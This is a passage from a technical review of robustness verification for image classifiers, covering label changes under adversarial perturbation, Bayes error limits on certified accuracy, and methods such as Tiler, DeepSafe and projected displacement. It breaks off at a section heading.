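Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if two of the four labellers gave its original label, or if one labeller gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or 7.3% of the test set. In about 280 of these (39%), most labellers saw the same wrong class as the classifier. The rest showed no clear object.

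These figures are uncertain because the panel was only three colleagues, who also made mistakes on the original images. The attack therefore accounts for only about two thirds of the gap between 90% and 100%. The study also started from images on which the classifier's output had changed, so these are not invariance adversarial examples for this classifier. Nobody searched around the other 7,371 seeds for images where the label changed but the output stayed the same.

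The study is nevertheless direct evidence against label purity. When a picture of a boat has been changed so that people see a car and the classifier labels it "car", the benchmark counts that label as an error. A more robust classifier that still output "boat" would score higher on the benchmark but be wrong about the changed picture. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid images from the benchmark, which would make scores fairer but also remove the examples that reveal mixed regions.

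Attacks on robust classifiers may be especially likely to change the true label. Such a classifier is unaffected by most meaningless changes, so an attack has to add something that resembles another object. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026), boats that a robustly trained classifier mistook for cars had acquired shapes like wheels. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) describes showing a lecture audience two attacked images within the 8/255 limit. Choosing from a short list of classes, most of the audience chose the same labels as the classifier, "road" for a house and "mountain" for the sea. With only two images and a short list, this evidence is anecdotal, but it is consistent with the larger study.

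Some researchers now choose a smaller radius to avoid changing an image's true label. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, uses 3/255 for greyscale images of tissue for this reason. It keeps the usual 8/255 for its other datasets, including CIFAR-10.

### Label changes within the measured class separation

For MNIST, Yang and colleagues measured r, half the minimum distance between classes, at about 0.37. The reliability models treat any cell with a smaller radius as having a single true label. The digits whose true label changed at radius 0.3 are within this limit, while the result for the classifier proved robust at radius 0.4 is just outside it.

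| Collection | Measured r | Cell radius used by Dong and colleagues | Radius at which people changed the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.369 | 0.300 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.106 | 0.100 | 0.031 |

For CIFAR-10, labels changed at less than a third of the cell radius. Tramèr and colleagues cite an experiment by Sharif, Bauer and Reiter in which images altered by 25/255 (0.098), almost exactly the cell radius, reliably fooled human labellers.

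A proof at radius 0.4 also covers the ball of radius 0.3. The classifier has a proof for 87% of the MNIST test images. If the 100 altered images are typical, 21% of the test images have a differently labelled image within 0.3. At least 8% of the test set must then be in both groups, or about 18% if the groups are unrelated. With only 100 images, the 21% could be off by about 8 points either way, but many seeds probably have both a valid proof and a mixed region at the radius Dong and colleagues used.

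These results are consistent with the measured distances between training images, but people can also read many images that lie between training images of different digits. If those images count as inputs, two inputs with different labels can be 0.3 apart, so r is at most 0.15. Siedel and colleagues, who use r as the radius for a test with random noise, point out that r does not reflect which changes people can see.

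### How often such inputs occur

The main dispute is whether those images count. An algorithm or a person with an image editor had to search for them, whereas the probability of misclassification per input (pmi) weights each input by how often it occurs in use. A cell could therefore contain billions of invariance adversarial examples and still have an impurity q of practically zero.

Random changes of the same size seldom alter what an image shows. Tramèr and colleagues themselves cite a change of 16/255 that makes a cat look like a shower curtain, and note that a random change of that size is meaningless. The arithmetic is heavily on the side of this reply. Suppose a digit changes its label only if 20 particular black pixels all rise to at least 0.2. If each can take any value from 0 to 0.3 with equal probability, one pixel does so with probability 1/3, and all 20 do so with probability

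(1/3)²⁰ ≈ 1 in 3.5 billion.

Even then, the new stroke would be hard to see, since the pixels around it would have changed at random too.

Zhao et al. and Dong et al. assume this kind of randomness. To estimate a cell's error by sampling, they need the distribution of inputs within it, which they assume is uniform, with every input equally likely. They expect this to be true in most cases because inputs so close together should differ only by noise. If they are right, the altered digits have almost no effect on pmi.

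The protection comes from the large number of pixels, so it does not extend to cells with few dimensions. If temperatures are uniformly distributed in the cell from 37.7 to 38.1 degrees, a quarter of them are above the fever threshold.

The reply also weakens the case for relying on proofs. A verifier is more useful than random sampling because it rules out even the rarest change of output. The proof therefore adds little to a large random sample unless rare inputs matter, and in that case the rare inputs with a different true label matter too. Where somebody has a motive to tamper with the inputs, images found by search become part of the operational profile.

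### When real variation is not uniform noise

Both groups say that a safety case would have to justify the uniform assumption, and they list the actual distribution within a small region among their unsolved problems. They mention lighting as a natural variation with its own distribution. Uniform noise changes each pixel independently, so a typical image drawn from a cell looks like the seed covered in static. In a real scene, neighbouring pixels change together. A shadow darkens a whole area, and a fainter pen makes a whole stroke paler. The uniform distribution gives such images almost no probability, even if cameras or scanners often produce them.

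Low contrast is a serious case because it brings images of different classes closer together. Suppose fog compresses the brightness of every photograph into the range from 0.45 to 0.55. Any two of these photographs then differ by at most 0.1 at every pixel, so a ball of radius 0.1 around one of them contains all the others, including pictures of every class that people can still recognise. Similarly, if digits are written in pencil so faint that no pixel exceeds 0.3, they all lie within 0.3 of one another.

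*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) treats weather and contrast as variations that leave an image's label unchanged. This is reasonable for individual images, since a boat in fog is still a boat. But a foggy boat can be much closer to a foggy car than the same boat and car are in clear weather, so a value of r measured on clear photographs does not apply to foggy ones.

MNIST does not reveal this problem because its preparation removes the variation. Tramèr and colleagues note that its digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so even an infinitely large version might not contain their altered images. An engineer who estimates the operational profile from such data will conclude that faint digits never occur, even if the classifier will be used to read forms filled in with pencil.

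Small or partly hidden objects cause similar trouble, depending on how the engineer measures distance. The cell models use the largest change to any one pixel, so an object's contrast matters but its size does not. If every part of a pedestrian differs from the road by at most 0.08 in brightness, the picture of the empty road lies within 0.1 of the picture with the pedestrian.

With straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, how far an image must move to lose an object also depends on the object's size. Erasing an object of 100 pixels that each differ from the background by 0.5 moves the image a distance of 5, while erasing one of 10,000 such pixels moves it 50. Because hiding a small object takes only a small change, Tramèr and colleagues expect mixed regions under this measure in any collection of images with small objects.

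Such images can matter even if they are rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 is a low-contrast image in a mixed cell, and half of these inputs have a true label different from their cell's label. These mismatches add 0.0005 to Q, the bound on the model's error. If the classifier outputs the cell's label throughout each of those cells, they also add 0.0005 to the true pmi, which is half the allowance when the target is 1 in 1,000. Sampling those cells uniformly would not reveal these errors, because the samples would be images of static labeled with the seed's label.

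## Inputs with more than one defensible label

In the examples so far, every input had one true label, even when a cell contained inputs with different labels. In the cell from 37.7 to 38.1 degrees, the hospital's rule clearly classifies each temperature, though the label changes at 38.0. A handwritten digit, however, can be ambiguous. Some people write a 1 as a stroke with a short bar at the top, and others write a 7 that way, so the image alone may not be enough to tell which digit it shows.

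Smaller cells reduce the effect of a sharp boundary, but they do not help with the ambiguous stroke, because even a cell containing only that stroke would have no single true label.

### What "correct" can mean

Suppose 100 people write exactly this stroke on a form, and 70 of them mean 1 and 30 mean 7. A correct output could be the most probable label, which is 1. It could be any label in an accepted set, here 1 or 7. Or it could be the label that some fact outside the image determines, in this case the digit the writer meant. The error rate on these 100 forms depends on the choice:

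| Output | Most probable label | Any accepted label | Digit the writer meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 7 | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The right choice depends on the consequences of an error. If the stroke is part of a postal code, the letter goes to the wrong town whenever the output differs from the digit the writer meant, even if the reading was reasonable. A set of accepted labels makes more sense for the underwater images with several objects that Dong and colleagues removed from their data, because one image can show both a pipe and a barrel. The most probable label is useful for comparing a classifier with the best possible one, since no classifier that sees only the image can do better than to output that label.

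Zhang and Sun illustrate the hidden-fact case with a photograph that seems to show a cat but could show a dog from behind. Only someone who knew how the photograph was taken could say which animal it shows. They argue that taking and compressing pictures always loses information, so some uncertainty about labels is inevitable.

If the label depends on a fact that is not in the input, the input alone does not determine whether an output is wrong. The probability of misclassification per input (pmi) must then be an average over input-label pairs. The impurity q of a cell becomes the probability that an input from the cell has a label other than the cell's, and the true error still differs from the measured error by at most q. If a cell labelled 1 contains only the ambiguous stroke, q is 0.3. A classifier that outputs 1 there has a measured error of 0 and a true error of 0.3.

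### Bayes error

The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach on a given distribution of inputs and labels. A classifier reaches it by outputting the most probable label for every input. It is then wrong whenever one of the other labels turns out to be the true one:

Bayes error = average over inputs x of [1 − probability of the most probable label at x].

For example, a classifier might have to read ones and sevens, a tenth of which look like the ambiguous stroke:

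| Image | Share of inputs | Probability of 1 | Probability of 7 | Lowest possible error | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear 7 | 0.40 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ambiguous stroke | 0.10 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.03 |

The Bayes error is 3%. More training data or a larger network cannot lower it, but a better scanner might, because it would change the inputs. The hospital's fever rule has a Bayes error of 0, even though some of the cells are mixed.

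The Bayes error is also a lower limit on Q, the probability that the next input has a label other than its cell's, because Q is the error rate of a classifier that gives each input its cell's label. In the example, Q and the true pmi are both at least 0.03 however small the cells are, even if a verifier has proved robustness in every cell.

### Spreading each label to its neighbours

Zhang and Sun studied how requiring robustness affects the Bayes error. A classifier that must output the seed's label throughout a region has to treat every input there as if it had that label, so an input close to several examples may receive several different labels. Zhang and Sun describe the result as a new distribution that spreads each example's probability evenly over the region around it. Sampling from this distribution means drawing an example, moving its input to a random point in its region and keeping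 the original label.

Suppose ten inputs lie in a row, each with probability 0.1, and the first five have the label A and the other five the label B. The Bayes error is 0. Now let each input share its label and its probability equally between itself and its two neighbours. The fifth position receives two parts of A and one part of B, and the sixth receives one part of A and two parts of B. Even the best classifier is now wrong a third of the time at both positions, so the Bayes error rises to

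2 × 0.1 × ⅓ ≈ 0.067.

Zhang and Sun prove that averaging class probabilities over the points around each input can never lower the Bayes error. After averaging, the classifier has to pick one class for all the surrounding points, whereas before it could pick the best class at each point separately. A single choice for all of them cannot give a lower error than the best choice for each.

The size of the increase depends on the distance over which the classes vary. On Moons, an artificial set of two crescents of points, spreading labels over a radius of 0.15 raised the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24%. On Chan, an artificial set whose classes vary over shorter distances, it rose from 5.39% to 9.66%, and a different class became the most common in the middle.

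If a classifier keeps the seed's label throughout a region, it also keeps it at a random point there. Its robust error, the share of seeds at which it fails the robustness test, is therefore at least the Bayes error after spreading. The minimum robust error can be much higher than that, because robustness requires the right output at every point, not just on average. In the row of ten, any classifier fails on at least two seeds, such as the fifth and sixth, so its robust error is at least 0.2.

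Zhang and Sun's full definition of robustness also requires every output in the region to match the input's own label. No classifier can satisfy this for an input that sometimes occurs with one label and sometimes with another, so each such input counts as a failure. This leads to a simple bound for K classes. At an ambiguous input, the most probable label has a probability of at least 1/K, so the input adds at most (K − 1)/K of its own probability to the Bayes error. Turning this around gives

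unavoidable robust error ≥ K/(K − 1) × Bayes error.

With ten classes and a Bayes error of 5%, the robust error is at least 10/9 × 5%, or about 5.6%. With two classes, it would be at least 10%.

The bound for ten classes is barely above 5% because it allows for inputs that are equally likely to belong to any of the ten classes. Most ambiguous inputs have only two or three plausible labels. If the ambiguous stroke makes up a tenth of the inputs to a classifier of the ten digits, the Bayes error is 3% and the bound is 3.3%, but the actual robust error is at least 10% because the classifier fails on every such stroke. The factor K/(K − 1) does not apply when evaluators compare outputs only with the seed's label. A classifier that always labels the stroke 1 then passes the test for the 70% of stroke seeds labeled 1.

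### The CIFAR-10 bound

Zhang and Sun calculate that certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 cannot exceed 67.49% at a radius of 2/255. The best training method they cite had reached 62.84% by 2023. They use the seed-label definition for the 67.49% bound because published accuracies rely on it.

Certified accuracy has risen a little since then. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, reports 64.43% at the same radius, averaged over six training runs. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, reach 65.08%. Both methods train a network to imitate a "teacher" that resists attacks well but is hard to verify. Melis and colleagues' teacher withstood a strong attack on 72% of the test images, but the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000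 seconds each. Certified accuracy is therefore low partly because robustness is hard to prove, whether or not any labels are ambiguous.

These results are below the 67.49% bound, but an older one exceeds it. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) certified 68.2% of the CIFAR-10 test images at this radius. It used randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to an input many times and outputs the class that the network gives most often. Each certificate comes from a statistical test and has at most a 0.1% chance of being false. *LipNeXt* (2026) rejects such certificates for security-critical uses because of this uncertainty. However, we would expect at most about 10 false certificates among 10,000 images, too few to explain the 71 images by which the result exceeds the bound. Chance in the choice of test images could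 still explain a difference of that size.

Results from attacks are harder to reconcile with the bound. If the bound holds, every classifier must have a misclassified input within 2/255 of at least 32.5% of seeds. But when Bartoldson and colleagues attacked their most robust classifier with changes of up to 8/255, it misclassified only 26.3% of the test images. Attacks can miss errors, but this one would have had to miss errors near more than 600 images, even though it searched regions with four times the radius.

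One reason to doubt the bound is that its formula considers only one classifier, and a different one can do better. Zhang and Sun take the best classifier for the spread-out distribution, find where its output changes, and count every input within the radius of such a boundary as an error. Suppose inputs are spread evenly along a line on which stripes of class A, 1.2 wide, alternate with stripes of class B, 1.0 wide, and the radius is 0.5. Only the middle 0.2 of each A stripe is more than 0.5 from a boundary, so the formula limits robust accuracy to 9%. But a classifier that always outputs A has a robust accuracy of 55%, because its output never changes and is right on 55% of seeds.

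The other weakness is that the formula needs the probability density of each class, which nobody knows for photographs. Zhang and Sun estimate it with kernel density estimation, the method of adding up curves that Zhao and colleagues use for the operational profile. CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 images to cover a space of 3,072 dimensions. The closest training images with different labels are 54/255 apart, and regions of radius 2/255 around two images can overlap only if the images are within 4/255 of each other, so spreading each training image's label over its region would create no conflict. The overlap that lowers the bound must therefore come from the estimated curves between the images. There may be real images there with uncertain labels, but the estimate is not evidence of how many.

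These problems do not affect the theorem that spreading cannot lower the Bayes error. The 67.49% figure is best read as a rough estimate, and it gives little information about how many CIFAR-10 regions are mixed.

Zhang and Sun's follow-up, *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024), relaxes the requirement of a constant output by counting an input as robust if at most a share κ of random changes to it alter the output. This raises the limit on accuracy, more so for larger κ, because a region can pass even if a small part of it lies across a boundary. The measured error λ in the cell model is a share of the same kind. But the relaxed definition does not require the unchanged outputs to match the neighbours' own labels. Zhang and Sun prove that the best classifier under this definition gives each input the most common output around it, which resembles the vote that labels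 an empty cell.

### Oracles that return a set of labels

When an input has several defensible labels, a change of output may not be an error. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, measured how often this happens. Their oracle returns a set of labels for each image, and they call a verifier's counterexample a "false positive" if the classifier's output is in the set for that image. In one example, a 0 also resembles a 6, and the network outputs 6 for a slightly altered copy.

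They ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 1,000 random images from MNIST and 1,000 from CIFAR-10. The three MNIST networks had two, four and six layers of 256 units and were tested at radii of 0.03 and 0.05. The three CIFAR-10 networks were small convolutional networks, tested at a radius of 0.03. Since people could not judge thousands of counterexamples, an ensemble of other classifiers acted as the oracle. It accepted a label if at least 3 of 9 classifiers output it for MNIST, or at least 4 of 13 for CIFAR-10.

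For a single network at radius 0.03, 48 of 695 counterexamples on MNIST (6.9%) and 12 of 615 on CIFAR-10 (1.95%) were defensible answers by this standard. Across all networks and radii, the totals were 190 of 3,320 on MNIST (5.7%) and 75 of 2,231 on CIFAR-10 (3.4%).

Afzal and colleagues then checked the counterexamples for those two networks by eye:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | 695 | 615 |
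| Accepted by the ensemble and by the manual check | 35 | 8 |
| Accepted by the ensemble only | 13 | 4 |
| Accepted by the manual check only | 44 | 27 |
| Defensible according to the manual check | 79 (11.4%) | 35 (5.7%) |

The paper gives 12.86% for MNIST, which does not match these counts, and 88.63% for the share of genuine errors, which does. The ensemble missed more than half of the MNIST answers that people found defensible, and about three quarters of those on CIFAR-10.

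A change of 0.03 is a tenth of the radius at which Tramèr and colleagues got people to read a different digit, so most of the 79 MNIST seeds must have been ambiguous before anyone altered them. Their regions are therefore ambiguous throughout rather than divided by a sharp boundary. Still, 79 of about 1,000 seeds is a surprisingly large number, since people in Tramèr and colleagues' experiment almost always agreed on unaltered digits. But the two studies asked different questions, and people who have to name one digit may all say "0" yet accept "6" as reasonable when a classifier gives it.

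Afzal and colleagues also propose a robustness property based on sets. If E(x) is the set of labels that the ensemble accepts for the seed x, the network is robust at x when

h(x′) is in E(x) for every x′ in the region, including x itself.

Under the new property, the output may switch between 1 and 7 within a region if the seed could be either. The verifier looks for an input where a label outside the defensible set scores highest. On MNIST, this change raised the number of proofs from 1,572 to 1,682 across the three networks and two radii. The increase is modest because many regions with a defensible counterexample also contain a real error. For example, for a seed that could be a 4 or a 9, the verifier first found an input that the network classified as a 4 and then, under the new property, one that it classified as an 8. For the network in the manual check, defensible answers fell to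 22 of 682 counterexamples, or 3.2%.

The main risk is that the classifiers in the ensemble, which stand in for people, learned from the same datasets as the network under test and may share its mistakes. If 4 of the 13 classifiers label a ship as an aeroplane, "aeroplane" enters the accepted set, and a network that outputs it throughout the region counts as robust. In practice, the manual check rejected 13 of the 48 MNIST answers that the ensemble had accepted. Afzal and colleagues mention an earlier property, affinity robustness, for which an expert supplies the sets of acceptable labels. This avoids the problem but requires human work.

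The property also applies the seed's set of accepted labels to the whole region, so it requires a version of label purity in which every input has that same set. Near a seed that could be a 4 or a 9, there may be an input that people would read only as a 9. A network that outputs 4 for that input satisfies the property but is wrong. The study contains no evidence on how common this is, because Afzal and colleagues examined only counterexamples, not the regions where the verifier had proved robustness.

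### How far people disagree about standard images

Zhang and Sun cite CIFAR-10H, a set of human labels for CIFAR-10 images, as evidence that Bayes errors are real. They report that people did not all give the same label to more than a third of the images. This sounds like a great deal of ambiguity, but each image received about 50 votes, and a single slip is enough to break unanimity. If every image were perfectly clear and each vote had a 1% chance of being a slip, the share of images without a unanimous label would be

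1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%.

A third of the images could therefore lack a unanimous label without any of them being ambiguous. The split of the votes is more informative than whether they were unanimous. An image with 49 votes for "cat" and one for "dog" is probably clear, whereas one with 30 and 20 probably is not. Guo's low error rate for CIFAR-10 does not capture this difference, because it depends only on which label got the most votes. The two sets of ImageNet annotations show that even careful relabelling does not remove disagreement.

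Votes are also an imperfect guide to the Bayes error, because the share of people who read the ambiguous stroke as a 7 can differ from the share of writers who mean 7 by it. Suppose 30% of readers see a 7. In a country where everyone puts a bar on their ones, nearly everyone who writes the stroke might still mean 1, and the Bayes error for that stroke would be close to 0. To estimate the Bayes error, an engineer needs the labels that writers intended, from the place where the classifier will be used.

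## Regions and checks built from the true label

A person who writes a digit on a form knows which digit it is before any classifier sees it. Engineers using a simulator can also know the true label in advance, because they choose the facts that determine it and then generate the input from those facts. Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, use this approach to prove that a network's outputs are correct, not just constant, on every input the simulator can produce.

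The Tiler method needs a description of the world in a few variables, a model of how each state of that world produces inputs, and a rule that gives the right answer for each state. In the first example, a camera looks at a straight road from a fixed height. The state consists of the camera's sideways offset from the centreline (−40 to 40 units of about 5 centimetres each) and its viewing angle (−60 to 60 degrees). The model traces a ray from the camera into the scene for each pixel, producing a 32 × 32 grey image. The network has to estimate the offset and the angle from this image, so the right answer is the state itself.

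Tiler then works in five steps:

1. Divide the state space into small tiles.
2. Compute the range of right answers in each tile.
3. For each pixel, compute the lowest and highest brightness that any state in the tile can produce. These limits form a box that contains every image from the tile.
4. Use a solver from robustness verification to bound the network's output over the box.
5. Compare the range of outputs with the range of right answers.

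If the right answers run from l to u and the outputs from l′ to u′, the error in the tile is at most

max(u′ − l, u − l′).

For the tile with offsets from 10.0 to 10.1, the solver might find outputs between 9.6 and 10.4. The output 10.4 might come from a state at 10.0, an error of 0.4, and the output 9.6 might come from a state at 10.1, an error of 0.5. The error bound is the larger of these, 0.5 units or 2.5 centimetres. A network that outputs 14 for every image in the box would pass a check for constant output, but its error bound would be 4. A perfect network would still get a bound of 0.1, because the comparison ignores which output goes with which state.

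### What Tiler proved

For the road, Yang and Rinard used 960,000 tiles and solved four optimisation problems for each, which took about 15 hours on 40 processors. They proved that the offset error is at most 12.66 units, or about 63 centimetres in a range of 4 metres, and that the angle error is at most 7.13 degrees. Across 99% of the state space, the offset bound is below 2.65 units, or 13 centimetres. By sampling states, they found actual errors of up to 9.12 units and 4.08 degrees, so most of the worst-case offset bound reflects actual network error.

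Their second example is a network that classifies a sign as a square, a triangle or a circle from the distances a laser sensor measures along 32 × 32 beams. The state consists of the sensor's distance and angle and the sign's shape. With 5,400 tiles per shape, Tiler proved the network correct on 96.9% of the state space, including every state with a triangle. With 21,600 tiles per shape, it proved 98.6%. Starting with large tiles and splitting only those that failed gave the same 98.6% in about a fifth of the time.

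The laser measurements contain random noise with no upper limit, so no finite box can hold every possible measurement. Yang and Rinard widen each box by five standard deviations on either side, which includes more than 99.9% of the measurements from any state in the tile. If all parts of the state space are equally likely in use, the probability of misclassification per input (pmi) is at most about 1.5%, with 1.4% from the unproved tiles and up to 0.1% from the noise. This bound does not assume that nearby inputs share a label.

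### Tiles with more than one right answer

In the road example, the right answer varies within every tile, which makes the error bound larger. Smaller tiles reduce this variation. In classification, Tiler gives no guarantee for a tile that contains two classes, so Yang and Rinard advise dividing the state space into tiles with one class each. This is easy for the signs because shape is a state variable, and no tile contains both a square and a circle.

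With tiles, the engineer doesn't have to place cell edges on an unknown boundary, because tile edges lie in the state space. The engineer knows which simulated signs are circles but still needs the network to recognise a circle from laser distances.

Tiler also handles inputs that several states can produce. Suppose the hospital's thermometer can be off by 0.2 degrees and the true label depends on the patient's real temperature. A tile of normal temperatures just below 38.0 and a tile of fevers just above it can both produce a reading of 38.0. Proving both tiles correct would require the network to output "normal" and "fever" for the same reading, so at least one proof must fail. A cell model would give that reading a single label and might report an error of 0.

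The boxes themselves can be mixed, since a box also contains inputs that no state in its tile produces. Yang and Rinard inspected some of the laser tiles that had failed and found counterexamples that did not look like the tile's own shape. Other counterexamples did look like the right shape, which pointed to a real weakness in the network. A mixed region here prevents a proof, whereas in a cell model it hides an error. Smaller tiles have tighter boxes, which helps to explain the rise from 96.9% to 98.6%.

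### Dependence on the simulator

Tiler's proof covers only the inputs that the simulator can produce. The simulated road has one shade of grey for the surface, one for the side lines, one for the centreline and a black sky, with no shadows, rain or other cars. To catch inputs that the simulator cannot produce, Yang and Rinard flag any image that lies in none of the boxes. Their detector accepted all 500 simulated images. It rejected all 500 images with random noise added to each pixel, and all 500 from a wider road with a double centreline.

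The detector protects the user, but it may reject almost every image if a real camera adds noise that the simulator lacks. It can also accept an image from outside the simulated world if that image falls inside a box. The network's output on that image stays within the proved range, but the tile's answer is not guaranteed to be correct for it.

A more realistic world needs more variables, and each one multiplies the number of tiles. Adding a third variable with 100 steps, such as the brightness of the road, would increase the computing time from 15 hours to about two months, and a fourth like it would increase it to 17 years. Splitting only the tiles that fail reduces this growth. In the road example, this method proved 99.7% of the state space within chosen error limits in 9 hours, compared with 45.5 hours when using small tiles everywhere. Yang and Rinard expect Tiler to work well when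 a few variables describe the world and engineers can model the sensor precisely, but photographs of dogs and cats meet neither condition.

### Clusters with one observed label

Labelled data can still shape the regions when there is no simulator. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) starts with k-means, a standard algorithm that divides points into k clusters by assigning each point to the nearest cluster centre, and sets k to the number of labels. If a cluster contains points with different labels, *DeepSafe* runs k-means again on that cluster alone, and repeats this until every cluster has only one label. In the paper's illustration with stars and circles, two mixed clusters become three clusters of stars and two of circles.

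A verifier then checks each cluster's region separately for each wrong label. An engineer might learn that a traffic-light classifier never mistakes green for red in a region, even if it sometimes mistakes green for yellow. Gopinath and colleagues applied this method to MNIST and to a network that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. They ruled out every wrong label in several regions and only some wrong labels in others.

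Unlike balls of a fixed radius, these regions adapt to the data. They can be large where only one class is present and must be small where classes mix, so a counterexample is more likely to be a real error. Gopinath and colleagues assume that every input in such a region should have the cluster's label, though they acknowledge that inputs near the region's edge may have other labels.

The agreement among the observed labels is weak evidence for this assumption because the algorithm guarantees that agreement, just as the choice of cell size did in the example with 250 × 250 cells. Even if the labels were random, the algorithm would produce clusters with one label each, using single-point clusters if necessary, unless the same input occurred with two different labels.

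The shape of the region also matters, because a ball around one cluster can include points from another. Gopinath and colleagues describe a cluster by its centre and the distance from there to its farthest member. Suppose there are stars at 0.9, 1.1 and 4 on a line, and circles at −2.2 and 0.2. The stars' centre is 2 and their farthest member is 2 away, so the ball runs from 0 to 4 and includes the circle at 0.2. That circle belongs to the other cluster, whose centre at −1 is closer to it. A smaller ball would exclude this circle but might still contain unobserved circles.

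For engineers who have no training data, Gopinath and colleagues also suggest clustering random inputs by the network's own outputs and then asking the user to check the labels. Without the user's check, this method would be as circular as the vote in an empty cell.

### Measuring movement towards another class

A ball allows changes of the same size in every direction. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* by altering a photograph of a rose hip with noise, motion blur, stronger colours and a change towards another class. The largest change to any one pixel is 240 of 255 brightness steps in all four versions, but only the change towards another class alters the true label.

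Their alternative, projected displacement, measures how far a change moves an input towards another class. For each direction that leads to another class, they compute

(distance moved in that direction) ÷ (distance in that direction at which the true label changes),

counting movement away from the other class as 0. The largest of these ratios is the "threat" of the change. For the patient at 37.9 degrees, the label changes after a rise of 0.1, so a rise of 0.05 has a threat of 0.5 and a rise of 0.2 has a threat of 2. A fall of 0.2 has a threat of 0. The region where the threat is below 1 contains every normal temperature and no fevers.

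Muthukumar and colleagues prove that the true labelling function always passes a robustness test with this measure at a threshold of 1. With ordinary balls, the true function can fail the test everywhere, as the parity example showed. But computing the measure exactly requires knowing where the true label changes, which is unknown.

They therefore estimate it from labelled data. For each image, they take the directions towards 50 training images from each of the other classes and assume that the label changes halfway there. In a simple case with two input numbers, the seed is at (0, 0) and the only example of another class is at (4, 0), so the label should change at a distance of 2:

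| Change to the seed | Length | Estimated threat |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (−1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 10) | 10 | 0 |

The estimate distinguishes between the first three changes even though they have the same length. Its weakness is visible in the last row, where the estimated threat is 0 even if another class lies in that direction, as long as the data contain no example of it.

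The halfway rule can also be wrong. In an MNIST experiment by Tramèr and colleagues, people saw a different digit in 37 of 100 images that an algorithm had moved at most 40% of the way towards that digit. The threat of such a change, measured towards that digit, is at most 0.8, which counts as safe.

Muthukumar and colleagues tested projected displacement on ImageNet with 150 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, compression, fog and frost, each applied to 5,000 images. They treated all of these as harmless. For changes that alter the label, they used the difference between two images from different classes, which amounts to replacing one with the other. Many corruptions were as large as a complete replacement when measured by the largest change to any one pixel, so no limit on that measure could exclude the replacements without also excluding many corruptions. A limit of 1 on projected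 displacement excluded the replacements and allowed most corruptions. The exceptions included severe weather effects, which remove most of a picture's content.

DreamSim, a measure of visual similarity trained on human judgements, separated the two groups about as well. Projected displacement needs no such training, which is useful for data that people cannot easily compare by eye. However, replacing a whole photograph is the easiest kind of label change to detect. The test contains no small changes, such as a faint extra stroke on a digit, and it compares averages over thousands of images, so it does not show that the region around any particular seed is pure.

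In a second test, Muthukumar and colleagues attacked six robust ImageNet classifiers with changes of up to 16/255, then adjusted the attacked images so that their threat was also small. Accuracy under attack rose from 25% to 32% for the best classifier and from 4% to 17% for the worst. Some rise was inevitable because the adjustment weakens the attack, and nobody checked whether the original attacks had changed the images' true labels. Muthukumar and colleagues also note that attacks designed for the threat limit would probably find more errors.

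Extra labels can refine the measure. If an outline marks which pixels belong to the object, changes to the background no longer count. In one example, this reduced the threat of a background change from 1.4 to 0 and raised that of a change to the object from 0.68 to 1.78. Even then, the check compares the output with the seed's label. Muthukumar and colleagues state that robust accuracy defined in this way measures stability, not correctness.

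### How much distortion people tolerate

When people supply the true labels, researchers can ask them directly how far an image may change. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) did this with about 2,000 participants, who looked for cars in distorted photographs. The eight distortions included frost, blur, noise and changes in brightness. Under the resulting rule, a change that doesn't affect people's decisions should not affect the classifier's either.

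Hu and colleagues chose the distortions from a checklist of computer vision hazards, to represent what a camera might encounter in use. They measure each distortion with a score for the loss of visible information rather than by its settings, because the same increase in brightness can help in a dark picture and hurt in a bright one. The score is 0 when people cannot see the change or when it improves the picture, and approaches 1 as the content disappears. The experiment gives a limit on this score for each distortion and each of two requirements.

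| Requirement | What must not get worse | Limit for frost |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness-preservation | the share of right answers | 0.84 |
| Prediction-preservation | the share of answers that stay the same | 0.91 |

Only the first requirement needs true labels. At a frost score of 0.87, a classifier must still give answers as stable as the second requirement demands, but it does not have to be as accurate as it is on clear pictures.

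These regions are far larger than the usual ones, which contain only changes that people can hardly see. Hu and colleagues show three distorted pictures of cars that people recognise easily but ResNet-50 does not. They checked 13 image classifiers against the requirements and report weaknesses that existing methods miss.

The human data justify giving a distorted picture the label of the original, which is only an assumption in the cell models. But they justify it only on average. Even within a limit where people's overall accuracy stays the same, the car may vanish from some pictures, such as those where it was already small and dark. The limits also come from one task, so an engineer with a road-sign classifier would need a new experiment.

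Both requirements are relative to a classifier's performance on clear pictures, so neither establishes that it is accurate. A classifier that answers "no car" to every picture satisfies both, because frost doesn't change its answers or, if the mix of pictures stays the same, its accuracy. Correctness-preservation helps bound pmi when combined with an ordinary test on clear pictures. If a classifier is wrong on 2% of clear pictures and meets this requirement for frost, it is wrong on at most 2% of pictures frosted within the limit, apart from sampling error.

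### The limits of any distance measure

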